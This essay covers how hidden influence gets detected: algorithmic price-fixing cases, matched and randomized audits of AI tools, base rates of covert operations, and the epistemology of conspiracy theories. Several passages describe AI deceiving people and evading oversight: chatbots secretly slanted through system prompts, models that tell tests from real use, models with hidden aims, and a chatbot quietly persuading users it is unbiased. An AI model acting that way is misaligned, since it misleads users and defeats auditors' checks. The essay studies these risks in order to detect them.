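The main American law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements rather than high prices. Two gas stations on the same road may charge the same price because they pay the same for fuel and can see each other's signs. Matching prices are therefore almost as likely without an agreement as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Clark and Ershov explain that a company that independently adopts pricing software doesn't break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the software then learns to avoid competing.

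American courts look for further facts, known as "plus factors", that would be surprising if each company had acted alone. A case about casino hotels in Atlantic City illustrates such factors. Guests accused six hotels of fixing room prices through Rainmaker, a program sold by Cendyn. They alleged a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, with the software company as the hub, the hotels as the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels as the rim.

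A district court dismissed the case in 2024 because it saw no rim. According to Morgan Lewis' *Cornish Adebiyi the Third Circuit Speaks on Pleading Standards* (2026), the judge reasoned that the hotels had subscribed at different times and were free to reject the program's suggestions. A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived the case on 29 July 2026. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* lists the allegations that persuaded it:

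- The hotels continuously sent Cendyn their current, non-public prices and occupancy, and knew that their competitors used the program too.
- They accepted its recommended prices 90% of the time.
- Room prices rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell.
- An empty room is especially costly for a casino, because guests gamble, so at least some of the hotels should have cut their prices.
- The hotels had been through years of financial hardship, had met at industry events and had suddenly changed long-standing practices.

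The 90% acceptance rate mainly shows that the program was in effect setting the prices. It is weaker evidence that the hotels coordinated, since a hotel acting alone might also follow good advice that often. The fall in occupancy is more useful because it makes it less likely that prices rose because of higher demand, which should have raised occupancy too. Higher costs could still explain both the higher prices and the lower occupancy. The shared private data is probably the strongest evidence, because a hotel has less reason to hand over its current figures if it expects competitors to use them to win its guests.

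The court also decided that the guests didn't have to explain how the program worked before they could obtain documents from Cendyn. This matters in any case about hidden influence, because the people affected can rarely see inside the system. But the ruling only allows the case to continue. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the court didn't find the software unlawful or decide how it worked.

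In August 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had rejected a similar case from Las Vegas about the same software. The guests in that case hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another, and they had dropped their claim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*. They think the two rulings arguably conflict, but the guests' different allegations may explain much of the conflict.

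### The rent-software cases

The largest cases concern rents. Tenants sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the companies deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The settlements are fairly weak evidence about what happened, because an innocent company might also pay to avoid a long trial.

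The government's allegations went well beyond parallel rents to include the use of competitors' private data, features that limited rent reductions, and meetings at which competing property managers shared sensitive information, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*. The Justice Department also alleged that Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, and other landlords had discussed such information with each other directly, Multifamily Dive reported. If true, those direct discussions would be evidence of coordination whether or not an algorithm was involved.

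Under the Justice Department's proposed settlement, RealPage could train its models only on data at least 12 months old, and not on leases still in effect. It also couldn't survey landlords for private information to use in its recommendations. If rents in buildings that use the software fell after these limits took effect, relative to rents in similar buildings that never used it, that would be evidence that the pooled data had kept rents high. If they didn't fall, that would be weaker evidence that the data hadn't kept rents high, because landlords may have got used to the higher rents, much as X's users kept following the accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

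Other cases were still open in early November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court had let a group of state attorneys general proceed against RealPage and three landlords, that the Justice Department had proposed a settlement with another large landlord, and that the District of Columbia had reached further settlements in its own case. In September, Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, advised companies to find out what data their pricing tools use and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. Glad pointed out that engineers, salespeople and executives may each know only part of how such an arrangement works. This makes it harder for any one of them to recognise a conspiracy, but it gives investigators more potential witnesses.

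### Matched applications

Software that helps to screen job applicants, approve loans or grade essays raises a similar problem, because each rejection comes with a plausible reason. Researchers used matched applications to study human discrimination in such decisions long before AI was involved. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more calls from employers than CVs with typically Black names, a difference that could not have been detected from any single employer's failure to call.

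AI tools are easier to test in this way than employers are, because a tester with access can submit the same application twice and change only one feature. Suppose a council uses an AI tool to recommend who should receive repair grants, and a tester submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a landlord or a tenant. Both applications get the same answer in 900 pairs, and in the other 100 the tool favours the tenant 62 times and the landlord 38 times. A tool with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven in only about one in fifty such tests. The tool recommends tenants 2.4 percentage points more often than landlords, a difference far too small for an applicant to notice.

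The method also works for grading. A tester could write pairs of essays, one for rent control and one against, and see which side gets better marks. It is hard to change only one feature, since one essay may be better than the other, so the tester would need many pairs and human graders who don't know the AI's marks. Even changing a name can change several things at once, such as the ethnicity, age and social class it suggests.

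A matched test measures the tool's recommendation, which the official may not follow. The test also finds only the biases that somebody thought to test for. A bank could check its lending software for bias by sex, age and postcode and still miss a preference for applicants who write in a particular style.

### A preference for machine-written text

Language models seem to have one such preference, for items described by a language model. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues showed models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. When asked to choose between the items, the models picked the one with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. The human judges were needed because the machine-written text might simply have been better. Testers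 also need to show each pair in both orders, since models can favour an option because of its position.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, describes simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates whose CVs came from the same model that did the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. The effect on real hiring may be smaller, especially where a recruiter reads every application.

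Nothing indicates that anybody ordered this tilt. If it occurs in real hiring, it would be a clear case of presence, slant and effect without direction. It would be hard to see from outside, because an employer would notice only that the shortlisted candidates wrote well. Once most applicants use the same model, the employer's records will also contain few human-written CVs for comparison.

### Assigning cases at random

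To find out whether an AI tool changes officials' decisions, researchers can give officials the tool in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) describes such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to release people before trial saw a computer-generated risk score in some cases. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. A simple formula produced the score, but the same design would work for a modern AI system.

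Such trials need many cases. Suppose officials approve 50% of landlords' appeals without AI and 52% with it. By the formula for comparing two versions of a chatbot, researchers would need about 9,800 appeals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Matched applications require fewer cases because the two applications in each pair differ only in the feature being tested. If one pair in ten gets different answers, about 2,000 pairs are enough to detect a two-point difference with the same probability.

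Two extra points of approval wouldn't prove a slant either, because the tool may have helped officials correct mistakes. Researchers should also check whether tenants' appeals changed in the same way, and have independent experts review a sample of the decisions.

Unrecorded AI use makes the problem worse. If officials secretly consult a chatbot in 30% of the supposedly unassisted cases, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many cases. Without records, researchers could try to infer AI use, as in the German study. For example, an official's letters might become longer, arrive sooner and contain more words common in AI writing, all starting in the same month. But a new manager or template could cause the same changes.

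| Method | Records of AI use | Comparable cases without AI | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes in behaviour | Not essential, but the date when the software became available helps | Similar places where nobody changed, and places where the effect shouldn't occur | Detailed histories of thousands of sellers or officials |
| Matched applications | Access to the tool that is actually in use | Human judgements of the same applications, if the question is whether AI added the tilt | About 2,000 pairs for a tilt of two points |
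| Random assignment | A log of every use, including unofficial use | Cases that officials decide without AI | About 9,800 per group for a tilt of two points |

Advice to governments often fails all three requirements. A minister may decide only once whether to cap rents, and researchers can't observe what the minister would have decided without the AI. They could still test the advice itself by giving the same briefing papers to several AI systems and to civil servants working without AI. Reviewers who don't know who or what wrote each piece of advice could then compare which options and objections it left out. This could reveal a slant in the advice, but not whether the advice changed the decision. Gradual drift across many such decisions in an institution would be even harder to attribute to AI, particularly if nobody had kept the drafts.

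## How common is hidden influence, and how much of it is found?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common hidden AI influence is. Studies of older kinds of secret activity suggest that secrets can last for many years and that normal scrutiny catches only about a third of corporate fraud. We can use these findings to estimate a rough starting probability for some kinds of covert AI influence, but not for aims that a model has picked up in training.

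A count of exposed cases is a minimum. The true total is the number found divided by the share found, and the share is usually unknown. If journalists have exposed ten chatbots with hidden slants, the total is 20 if they find half of such cases and 200 if they find one in twenty. Studying the ten more closely won't show which total is right. Recent years will also appear to have had fewer cases than they did, because evidence takes time to come out.

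A rate also depends on the reference class, the group of cases being counted. The rent-control chatbot could be counted among sources of political information, commercial products, or products owned by large companies. Hidden influence may be common in one of these classes and rare in another, so it helps to look at several before settling on a number.

### Secret help in foreign elections

In *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, the political scientist Dov Levin (2016) counted the times the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side in another country's national election between 1946 and 2000. He found 117 interventions, 81 of them American. Seven elections were counted twice because the two powers backed opposite sides, and four interventions were in elections that weren't really competitive. The interventions therefore affected about 106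 of the period's 937 competitive elections, or 11.3%.

An act counted as an intervention only if the foreign power meant it to help or hurt one side and it carried a significant cost, such as money or the risk of a damaged relationship. Praising a candidate didn't qualify. Levin classed an intervention as covert if the average voter didn't know about the important acts or didn't know they were connected to the election. By this standard, 64.1% of interventions were covert. In 1969, for example, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to a Thai party, and the committee that approved the money recorded that the purpose was to improve the party's chances.

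For each covert case, Levin required an official admission, government documents, testimony from officials who had taken part, or reporting by journalists with very good sources. Much of the evidence on Soviet cases comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who spent 12 years summarising secret files and then smuggled the summaries to the West. Levin limited the count to these two powers because their secrets are unusually well documented, and stopped at 2000 because evidence about later cases might not have emerged yet.

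Known covert interventions therefore affected at most 8% of competitive elections (75 out of 937). The count of 75 is a minimum for the two powers and leaves out interventions by every other country. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended the dataset to 2014 and repeated the search of the earlier years. The period grew by 25.5% and the number of cases by 37.4%. The difference doesn't measure the share of cases that the first search missed, because interventions may also have become more frequent.

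Counting accusations would have overstated the amount of meddling. Levin found that false accusations were fairly common, and that some were disinformation meant to distract from a real intervention on the other side.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

Some secrets last even though many people suspect them. In June 1950 a conference of writers and scholars in West Berlin gave rise to the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded. The Congress published magazines such as *Encounter* and held dozens of conferences. According to the CIA's *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, even Melvin Lasky, the journalist who did most to organise the Berlin meeting, didn't know the agency was behind the plan. Some observers suspected from the start that the American government was involved, because Lasky worked for its occupation authorities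 in Germany.

Reading the magazines more carefully would not have exposed the arrangement. The contributors were independent-minded, some were critical of the United States, and many would presumably have written much the same things without the money. Readers didn't know who had chosen to pay for these writers rather than others. The arrangement involved both direction and concealment, as those terms are used for chatbots, but the text contained little evidence of either.

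The New York Times mentioned the subsidy in April 1966, according to Persuasion's *The Long War of Ideas*, but the larger exposure began in February 1967 with a different organisation, the National Student Association. Michael Wood, a former staff member, told the magazine *Ramparts* that the CIA was funding the association. According to a declassified internal CIA history, reporters confirmed the tip by tracing the association's money to a handful of foundations with no visible income of their own. The same foundations led to other groups, including the Congress. Within a week, the press had exposed secret funding of dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations. That May, Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible, admitted in print that the agency had subsidised *Encounter* for more than ten years, according to Spartacus Educational's *Thomas Braden*.

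According to the internal history, the operation ran for 16 years. By the time *Ramparts* published, the CIA had already arranged its separation from the Congress, so exposure came too late to prevent most of whatever influence the operation had. An estimate of the number of secretly funded organisations made in January 1967 from the confirmed cases would have been far too low. The number of known cases jumped in February, although the organisations themselves had not changed, because they had shared the same funding channels and one discovery led to the rest.

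However, we can't estimate how common hidden influence is from one famous case. We know about the Congress only because somebody exposed it. There may have been many similar operations that nobody exposed, or very few.

### What a sudden rise in scrutiny reveals

To estimate the hidden share, researchers need a group of cases that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than usual. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the clients of Arthur Andersen, the collapsed firm that had audited the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion too. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems, and journalists and investors betting on falling share prices also examined them. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen clients.

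The researchers compared 353 of these companies with 2,404 that had used other auditors. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because it had already begun, the companies couldn't have avoided it in response to the new scrutiny. The calculation is then simple:

share normally caught = rate of exposed fraud under normal scrutiny / rate of exposed fraud under intense scrutiny

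Suppose that new auditors expose fraud at 30 of every 1,000 former Andersen clients, and that fraud comes to light at 10 of every 1,000 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the new auditors found all of it at the former Andersen clients, then normal scrutiny catches a third of fraud. If the new auditors missed some, normal scrutiny catches less than a third, so the method gives an upper limit on the share caught.

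Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct and estimated that 29% to 52% of it is caught, depending on the measure. Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines frauds that auditors detected and corrections to published accounts, the two measures for which a thorough search by new auditors should have found nearly every case.

The main objection is that Andersen's clients might have been more dishonest to begin with. The researchers found no sign of this on eight measures from 1998 to 2000. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups. That result makes it unlikely that the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, since the former Andersen clients should then have had fewer left to find.

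The 33% is less reliable as an estimate for fraud, because a correction to a company's accounts isn't proof of fraud. Companies made 168 corrections, while auditors detected only 21 of the frauds. A nervous new auditor might also have insisted on correcting borderline figures that another would have accepted, in which case the 33% would understate the share normally caught. The general finding is safer than the exact figure, since all four measures suggest that about half or more of misconduct stays hidden.

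The same method could work for AI. Suppose a court picks 100 AI companies at random and orders them to open their instructions and logs to investigators, who find hidden slants at nine. Over the same period, normal scrutiny reveals hidden slants at three of 100 other companies. Normal scrutiny would appear to catch at most a third of hidden slants. With numbers this small, though, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about one time in seven even if both approaches were equally likely to find a slant.

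### Two observers

A second method requires only two separate searches and doesn't depend on a scandal. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one group of monitors finds 40 covert AI campaigns and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the campaigns, then its 40 cases are 40% of the total:

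total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the two groups found 58 different campaigns (40 + 30 − 12), so both missed 42 of the estimated 100. This estimate is imprecise because the overlap could easily have been 9 or 15 by chance, which would have given a total of 133 or 80.

The larger problem is the assumption of independence, which means that a campaign on one list is no more and no less likely than any other to be on the second list. Here are the ways it could fail:

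- **Shared information.** If an AI company passes its findings to a social network, the same campaigns will appear on both lists. The overlap grows and the estimated total becomes too small.
- **Easy cases.** Both groups will tend to find clumsy campaigns, which has the same effect. If there were another 300 campaigns so careful that neither group could ever find them, the lists would look exactly the same and the estimate would still be 100.
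- **Specialisation.** If one group watches posts in English and the other watches posts in Russian, they will overlap less than they should, and the estimate will be too large.

Mistakes in the lists can also make the estimate too high. Two groups may describe one campaign under different names, which hides some of the overlap. If the true overlap were 20 rather than 12, the total would be 60. False alarms usually inflate the estimate too, because the groups rarely make the same false accusation, so the lists get longer while the overlap stays the same.

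For covert influence, the most serious problems are probably that the two searches share information and that both find the easy cases, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A third search using a different method, such as an appeal to former employees, would help check it.

### How long can many people keep a secret?

People often dismiss a suspected conspiracy on the grounds that somebody would have talked. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula. Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and that each has a small probability *p* of leaking it in any year, on purpose or by accident. Then:

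probability of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year. The formula uses this as the yearly rate of exposure, so the secret is less likely to survive with every year and every extra person.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. He assigned 30,000 people and six years to PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; 6,700 people and 25 years to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and 500 people and six years to unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out within those years. This gives about 4 leaks per million people per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 for the FBI.

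Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that at most 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with less than a 5% risk of exposure. Over 25 years, the limit was 502. A faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of being exposed in under four years.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in the formula for groups that change in size, but did not change the results for groups of constant size. Little Atoms called the model "a standard probability curve with some improbable assumptions plugged into it", although it accepted that very large conspiracies are hard to hide.

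In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises objections that are more damaging, some of them from the philosophers M Dentith and David Coady. All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, so we can't use them to work out how many others lasted. The people who exposed them also weren't conspirators. Snowden, for example, discovered a programme that others were running. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in medical journals. Coady adds that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim, as the Congress for Cultural Freedom largely had by 1967.

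Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions, as if everyone at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM. Grimes did this on purpose, because assuming a larger group lowers the estimated chance that any one member leaks. But the result is a leak rate per employee, which doesn't apply to a small group of insiders. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the rate per insider would have been 100 times higher.

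These doubts matter more for a slanted chatbot, which might need only a few people, than for a faked moon landing. If 20 people know about the slant, the chance that one of them exposes it within ten years is less than 0.1% at Grimes's lowest rate, about 5% at the FBI rate and about 8% at the higher PRISM rate. If 1,000 people know, the chance is 4% at the lowest rate and 89% at the FBI rate. The model supports the idea that somebody would have talked about an enormous conspiracy, but even if its assumptions hold, it gives little reason to expect that a small one would be exposed.

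### Fewer accomplices, more records

AI could make secrets easier to keep because it replaces people who might talk. A newspaper owner who wants slanted coverage has to involve editors and reporters, while a chatbot company may be able to slant its chatbot's answers by adding one sentence to a system prompt. In Forethought's scenario, where a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems, the number of human accomplices could fall almost to zero.

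But a slanted AI system also leaves evidence that a spoken order to an editor doesn't. The instruction exists as text, and the company may have logs of who changed it and when. Anyone can question the system thousands of times, and people who have a copy of the model can keep testing it for years. The New York Times could reconstruct Grok's drift because the old prompts still existed. Grimes's model covers only leaks from insiders, so it leaves out this kind of discovery.

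If automation reduces the number of people who know about a slant from 1,000 to 20, the chance that no insider exposes it within ten years rises from 11% to 95% at the FBI rate. If outside auditors also have a 10% chance of finding the slant each year, the chance that it stays hidden for the decade falls to about 33%. AI therefore makes the secret much safer when there are no outside audits, but good audits may leave it less safe than many secrets that depend on people staying silent.

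Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The company usually controls the logs and can delete them, and it can withdraw an old model before anyone tests it. Testing may also be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so problems could go undetected before release.

### What AI companies catch

AI companies can see some covert campaigns because the people running them use the companies' models. The cases they have reported, such as Doppelganger's translated articles, are mostly ordinary propaganda and marketing done faster. Few of the political campaigns seem to have reached many real people, judging by OpenAI's first report and the investigations that Bengio and colleagues reviewed.

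The campaigns that AI companies catch don't show that covert AI campaigns rarely work, because the companies are more likely to catch careless operators, who may also be worse at persuasion. Each company also sees only its own customers, not people who run downloaded models. Incident observatories, which collect published reports of harm, have the same gaps. Social networks could fill some of them, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, which weakens a network's incentive to look. They also note that the Russian campaign of 2016 aimed partly to spread distrust, and that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason. A small audience therefore doesn't by itself show that a campaign failed.

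These reports describe what customers did with a company's models. They give almost no evidence about whether the company itself was steering the answers.

### A starting probability for each source

The reference classes give quite different base rates. Known covert interventions affected up to 8% of elections. Dyck and colleagues estimate that in an average year 10% of large listed American companies commit alleged securities fraud, and 41% misreport their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical errors. If the auditor's test, with its likelihood ratio of 18, flagged a chatbot, the probability that it was deliberately slanted would be 61% with a base rate of 8%, 67% with a base rate of 10%, and 93% with a base rate of 41%.

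None of these classes is obviously the right comparison. The 41% seems the least suitable, because it includes a lot of misreporting that nobody would call a plot. The 10% is closer, since it concerns large companies that mislead people for gain. But fraud is illegal and a hidden political slant often isn't, so companies might be less afraid to try a slant. A slant could also hurt a company more than it helps if users discover it. The ranges below are judgements based on these comparisons, and someone with better evidence about a particular company should adjust them.

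| Source | Claim | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The maker of a major chatbot secretly tilts its answers on at least one subject this year | 1% to 10% |
| Company | It does so on one subject named in advance | 0.1% to 1% |
| Third party | Somebody somewhere is using AI for covert influence | Close to 100% |
| Third party | The United States or Russia covertly intervenes in a given competitive national election, with or without AI | 8% to 25% |
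| Third party | An outsider has tampered with a given model during its development | No defensible range |
| Learned aims | A given model in public use tries to influence people for a hidden aim of its own | No defensible range |
| Unintended drift | A given chatbot has an unintended slant on at least one contested subject | Above 90% |
| Unintended drift | It has one on a named subject and in a named direction | 20% to 50% |

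The range for one named subject assumes that a company has about ten subjects it might want to slant, so the journalist's original 1% for rent control was at the high end. For elections, the lower figure is Levin's count of known covert cases, and the upper figure assumes that historians have found only a third of all covert cases. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for such well-documented powers, although cheap online campaigns may have made small attempts more common since 2000. The figures for drift are high because audits often find slants that rival models share.

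There is no suitable set of cases for estimating how often models learn hidden aims. Researchers have deliberately trained models to pursue hidden objectives, but those models are useful for testing detectors and don't show how often hidden aims arise in ordinary training. A search that finds nothing could still set an upper limit. If auditors tested 60 randomly chosen models and found no hidden aims, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of models had an aim that the test would detect. If the test caught only one hidden aim in five, the limit for models with any hidden aim would be about 25%. Nobody knows what share of real hidden aims such a test would catch, so auditors can't yet set even an upper limit for learned aims or for tampering during development.

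The difference between how common drift and steering are matters most once somebody has found a slant. Suppose the rent-control chatbot clearly favours tenants, and that the starting probabilities were 30% for an unintended slant and 0.5% for a secret order. Both would produce the same answers, so finding the slant leaves drift 60 times as probable as steering. The journalist thought the former employee's testimony was ten times as likely if the company was steering the chatbot as if it was not, so taking the testimony into account would leave drift six times as probable.

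## When is the suspicion reasonable, and when is it paranoia?

A suspicion of covert influence is reasonable if evidence could weaken it and it doesn't require distrusting nearly everyone who has investigated it. It is closer to paranoia when the person holding it responds to every failed search by adding more people to the plot. What the suspicion is about doesn't determine whether it is reasonable. If there is a 1% to 10% chance that the maker of a major chatbot is secretly tilting its answers on something this year, the suspicion is worth checking, even though it is probably wrong about any given company.

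### Keeley's argument

Philosophers have argued about this for decades under the heading of conspiracy theories. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the actions of a small group working in secret. Watergate fits the definition, so it can't be irrational to believe every such theory. Keeley looked for a feature that would mark out the bad ones in advance and didn't find one. Instead he offers an argument about what happens to some theories as they get older:

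1. People have personally checked very little of what they know. They believe that gold is an element because they trust laboratories, journals and universities.
2. For public events, they rely in the same way on the press, the courts and official investigators.
3. When these bodies look for a plot and don't report one, a believer who won't give up the theory has to say that they were fooled or have joined in.
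4. Each addition makes the plot larger and harder to believe, and leaves the believer with fewer sources to trust.
5. A believer who carries on long enough has no good grounds for believing anything about public life, so the theory is no longer warranted.

Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Some people suspected that a law enforcement agency had known about the plot and bungled its chance to stop it, partly because of a claim that none of the agency's staff were in the building at the time. At first the theory required only a few guilty agents. After the FBI and the newspapers investigated and reported no such thing, they had to be part of the conspiracy too. Keeley calls unexplained details like the staff's reported absence "errant data", and points out that even a perfect theory would leave some of them unexplained, because some of the reports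 are false.

Keeley's objection is that such theories require more and more distrust, not that they are impossible to refute. A believer may reasonably expect some false trails because conspirators, unlike neutrinos, try to avoid detection. Richard Nixon did, and investigators who had dropped the Watergate theory at the first contrary evidence would have dropped a true theory.

### The replies

In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, Pigden reduces this argument to two premises and rejects both. Pigden calls it dubious that nobody should believe a thesis that implies so much lying that testimony in general becomes unreliable, and false that many conspiracy theories imply this. Pigden thinks a rule against believing in conspiracies would do more damage, because history is full of them. Under that rule, historians could accept that somebody found gunpowder under the English Parliament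 in 1605, but not that Guy Fawkes and his confederates had put it there.

Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, wants people to stop using the term "conspiracy theory" altogether, because it discredits a claim before anyone has examined it. Dentith (2016), in *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously*, defends "particularism", the position that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own evidence rather than dismissed as one of a kind.

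Keeley never proposed the blanket rule that Pigden's reply defeats, and Dentith even counts Keeley as a particularist. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, argue that much of the dispute is verbal, because the two sides mean different things by "conspiracy theory". The remaining disagreement is mostly about Keeley's third step, which concerns how many people would have to be lying or fooled. The suspicion that a company has added one sentence to its chatbot's instructions may require only five such people, so Keeley's argument barely weakens it. The argument is a serious problem for the suspicion that every AI company is slanting its chatbot and that the auditors, newspapers and universities all know.

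AI complicates Keeley's argument, which assumes that a plot can only corrupt more sources by recruiting or deceiving them one at a time. If the journalist, the council's researchers and the auditor all use the same slanted chatbot to read up on rent control, one instruction to the chatbot could affect all three without any of them joining the plot. The remedy is to find sources that don't depend on the chatbot, such as rent records or studies from before its release.

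### Sunstein and Vermeule

In *Conspiracy Theories*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) ask why people believe theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. They reject mental illness as a general explanation because such beliefs are too common. Instead they blame a "crippled epistemology", by which they mean that believers have few relevant sources, and much of what those sources contain is wrong. A person whose friends all repeat the same story may be reasoning quite well from poor information. Sunstein and Vermeule add that governments in countries with a free press struggle to keep misdeeds hidden for long, so a theory about a secret government plot is less likely to be true there than under a dictatorship.

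Their best-known proposal is "cognitive infiltration". Government agents would join groups of believers, sometimes under false names, and introduce doubts and new information.

Coady objects that Sunstein and Vermeule say their article is about bad conspiracy theories but then make claims about conspiracy theories in general. Their evidence that secrets don't last is also weak. They cite the illegal surveillance of Americans and the CIA's secret prisons, but both stayed hidden for years, and both, like Grimes's examples, are secrets that came out. Coady's strongest objection is that infiltration would itself be a government conspiracy. If its targets found out, as Sunstein and Vermeule's own reasoning suggests they would, they would add a true conspiracy theory to the ones they already had.

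Likewise, if a chatbot company tried to calm its critics by instructing its chatbot to quietly talk users out of the idea that the chatbot was influencing them, the idea would be correct.

### A hypothesis that nothing can support

Sunstein and Vermeule also describe conspiracy theories as self-sealing. Probabilities show what is wrong with counting every possible observation in a hypothesis's favour.

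Suppose an audit of the rent-control chatbot can have three results, and an unsteered chatbot has a 20% chance of appearing to favour tenants, a 10% chance of appearing to favour landlords and a 70% chance of appearing balanced. The probabilities of the three results must also add up to 100% for a steered chatbot, so they can't all be high. Yet someone who believes the chatbot is steered can make each result sound like just what steering would produce, by saying that a lean towards tenants would reveal the company's politics, a lean towards landlords would reveal its investors' interests, and balance would reveal how well it hides the steering.

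If the believer assigns each of the three results a probability of one third, balance is less than half as probable with steering as without it, so a balanced result counts against steering. The believer could reply that good steering is invisible, and that a steered chatbot would produce each result as often as an unsteered one. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so no result can support or refute the hypothesis, and a suspicion that started at 1% has to stay at 1%. Someone who has become more confident anyway has probably switched between versions of the hypothesis after seeing each result.

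In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) gives a recipe for building a conspiracy theory about any event. The theorist treats the official account as a cover story, finds somebody who benefited, reads missing evidence as a sign of the plotters' skill, and treats critics as accomplices or dupes. Because the recipe works for any culprit, it produces many incompatible theories that fit the facts equally well, most of which must be false. In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, Napolitano accepts that a believer in a plot should expect some planted evidence, but denies that this could justify resisting all counter-evidence.

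Keeley's spreading distrust can also be quantified. Suppose the journalist thinks there is a 20% chance of steering. An auditor, a newspaper and a university then test the chatbot separately, and all three report nothing. An honest tester would miss real steering 10% of the time and wrongly report it 5% of the time. The journalist also thinks there is a 5% chance that the company has corrupted any given tester, which would then report nothing whatever it found. After the three reports, the probability of steering falls below 0.1%. If the chatbot were steered despite those reports, there would be a 72% chance that the company had corrupted at least one of the three.

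If the journalist instead puts the chance of corruption at 50% for each, the probability of steering still falls to about 4%. It would stay at 20% only if the journalist were certain that all three were corrupt or useless. If the chance of corruption is the original 5% but all three relied on one contractor's data, the probability of steering also falls only to about 4%, because the three amount to a single check.

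Boudry argues that silence about an alleged plot becomes stronger evidence against it as investigations pile up. This happens faster for larger plots. Preparing the Twin Towers for demolition would have taken dozens or hundreds of people several weeks, so the lack of a single witness is very strong evidence against it. But one engineer could change a system prompt in an afternoon, so silence about that is much weaker evidence unless somebody has had access to the company's records.

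### Why true reports get dismissed

Martha Mitchell's husband, John, ran President Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign. After the Watergate burglars were arrested that June, she told reporters that the campaign was involved in dirty tricks. She also said that a guard had kept her in a California hotel room, torn the telephone from the wall and held her down while a doctor sedated her. Nixon's allies told people that she drank and was unstable. James McCord, one of the burglars, later backed up her account of the hotel room, and investigations proved her right about the campaign. Psychologists now use the term "Martha Mitchell effect" when someone, often a clinician, mistakes a justified belief for a delusion, according to the dictionary definition in MEpedia's *Martha Mitchell effect*.

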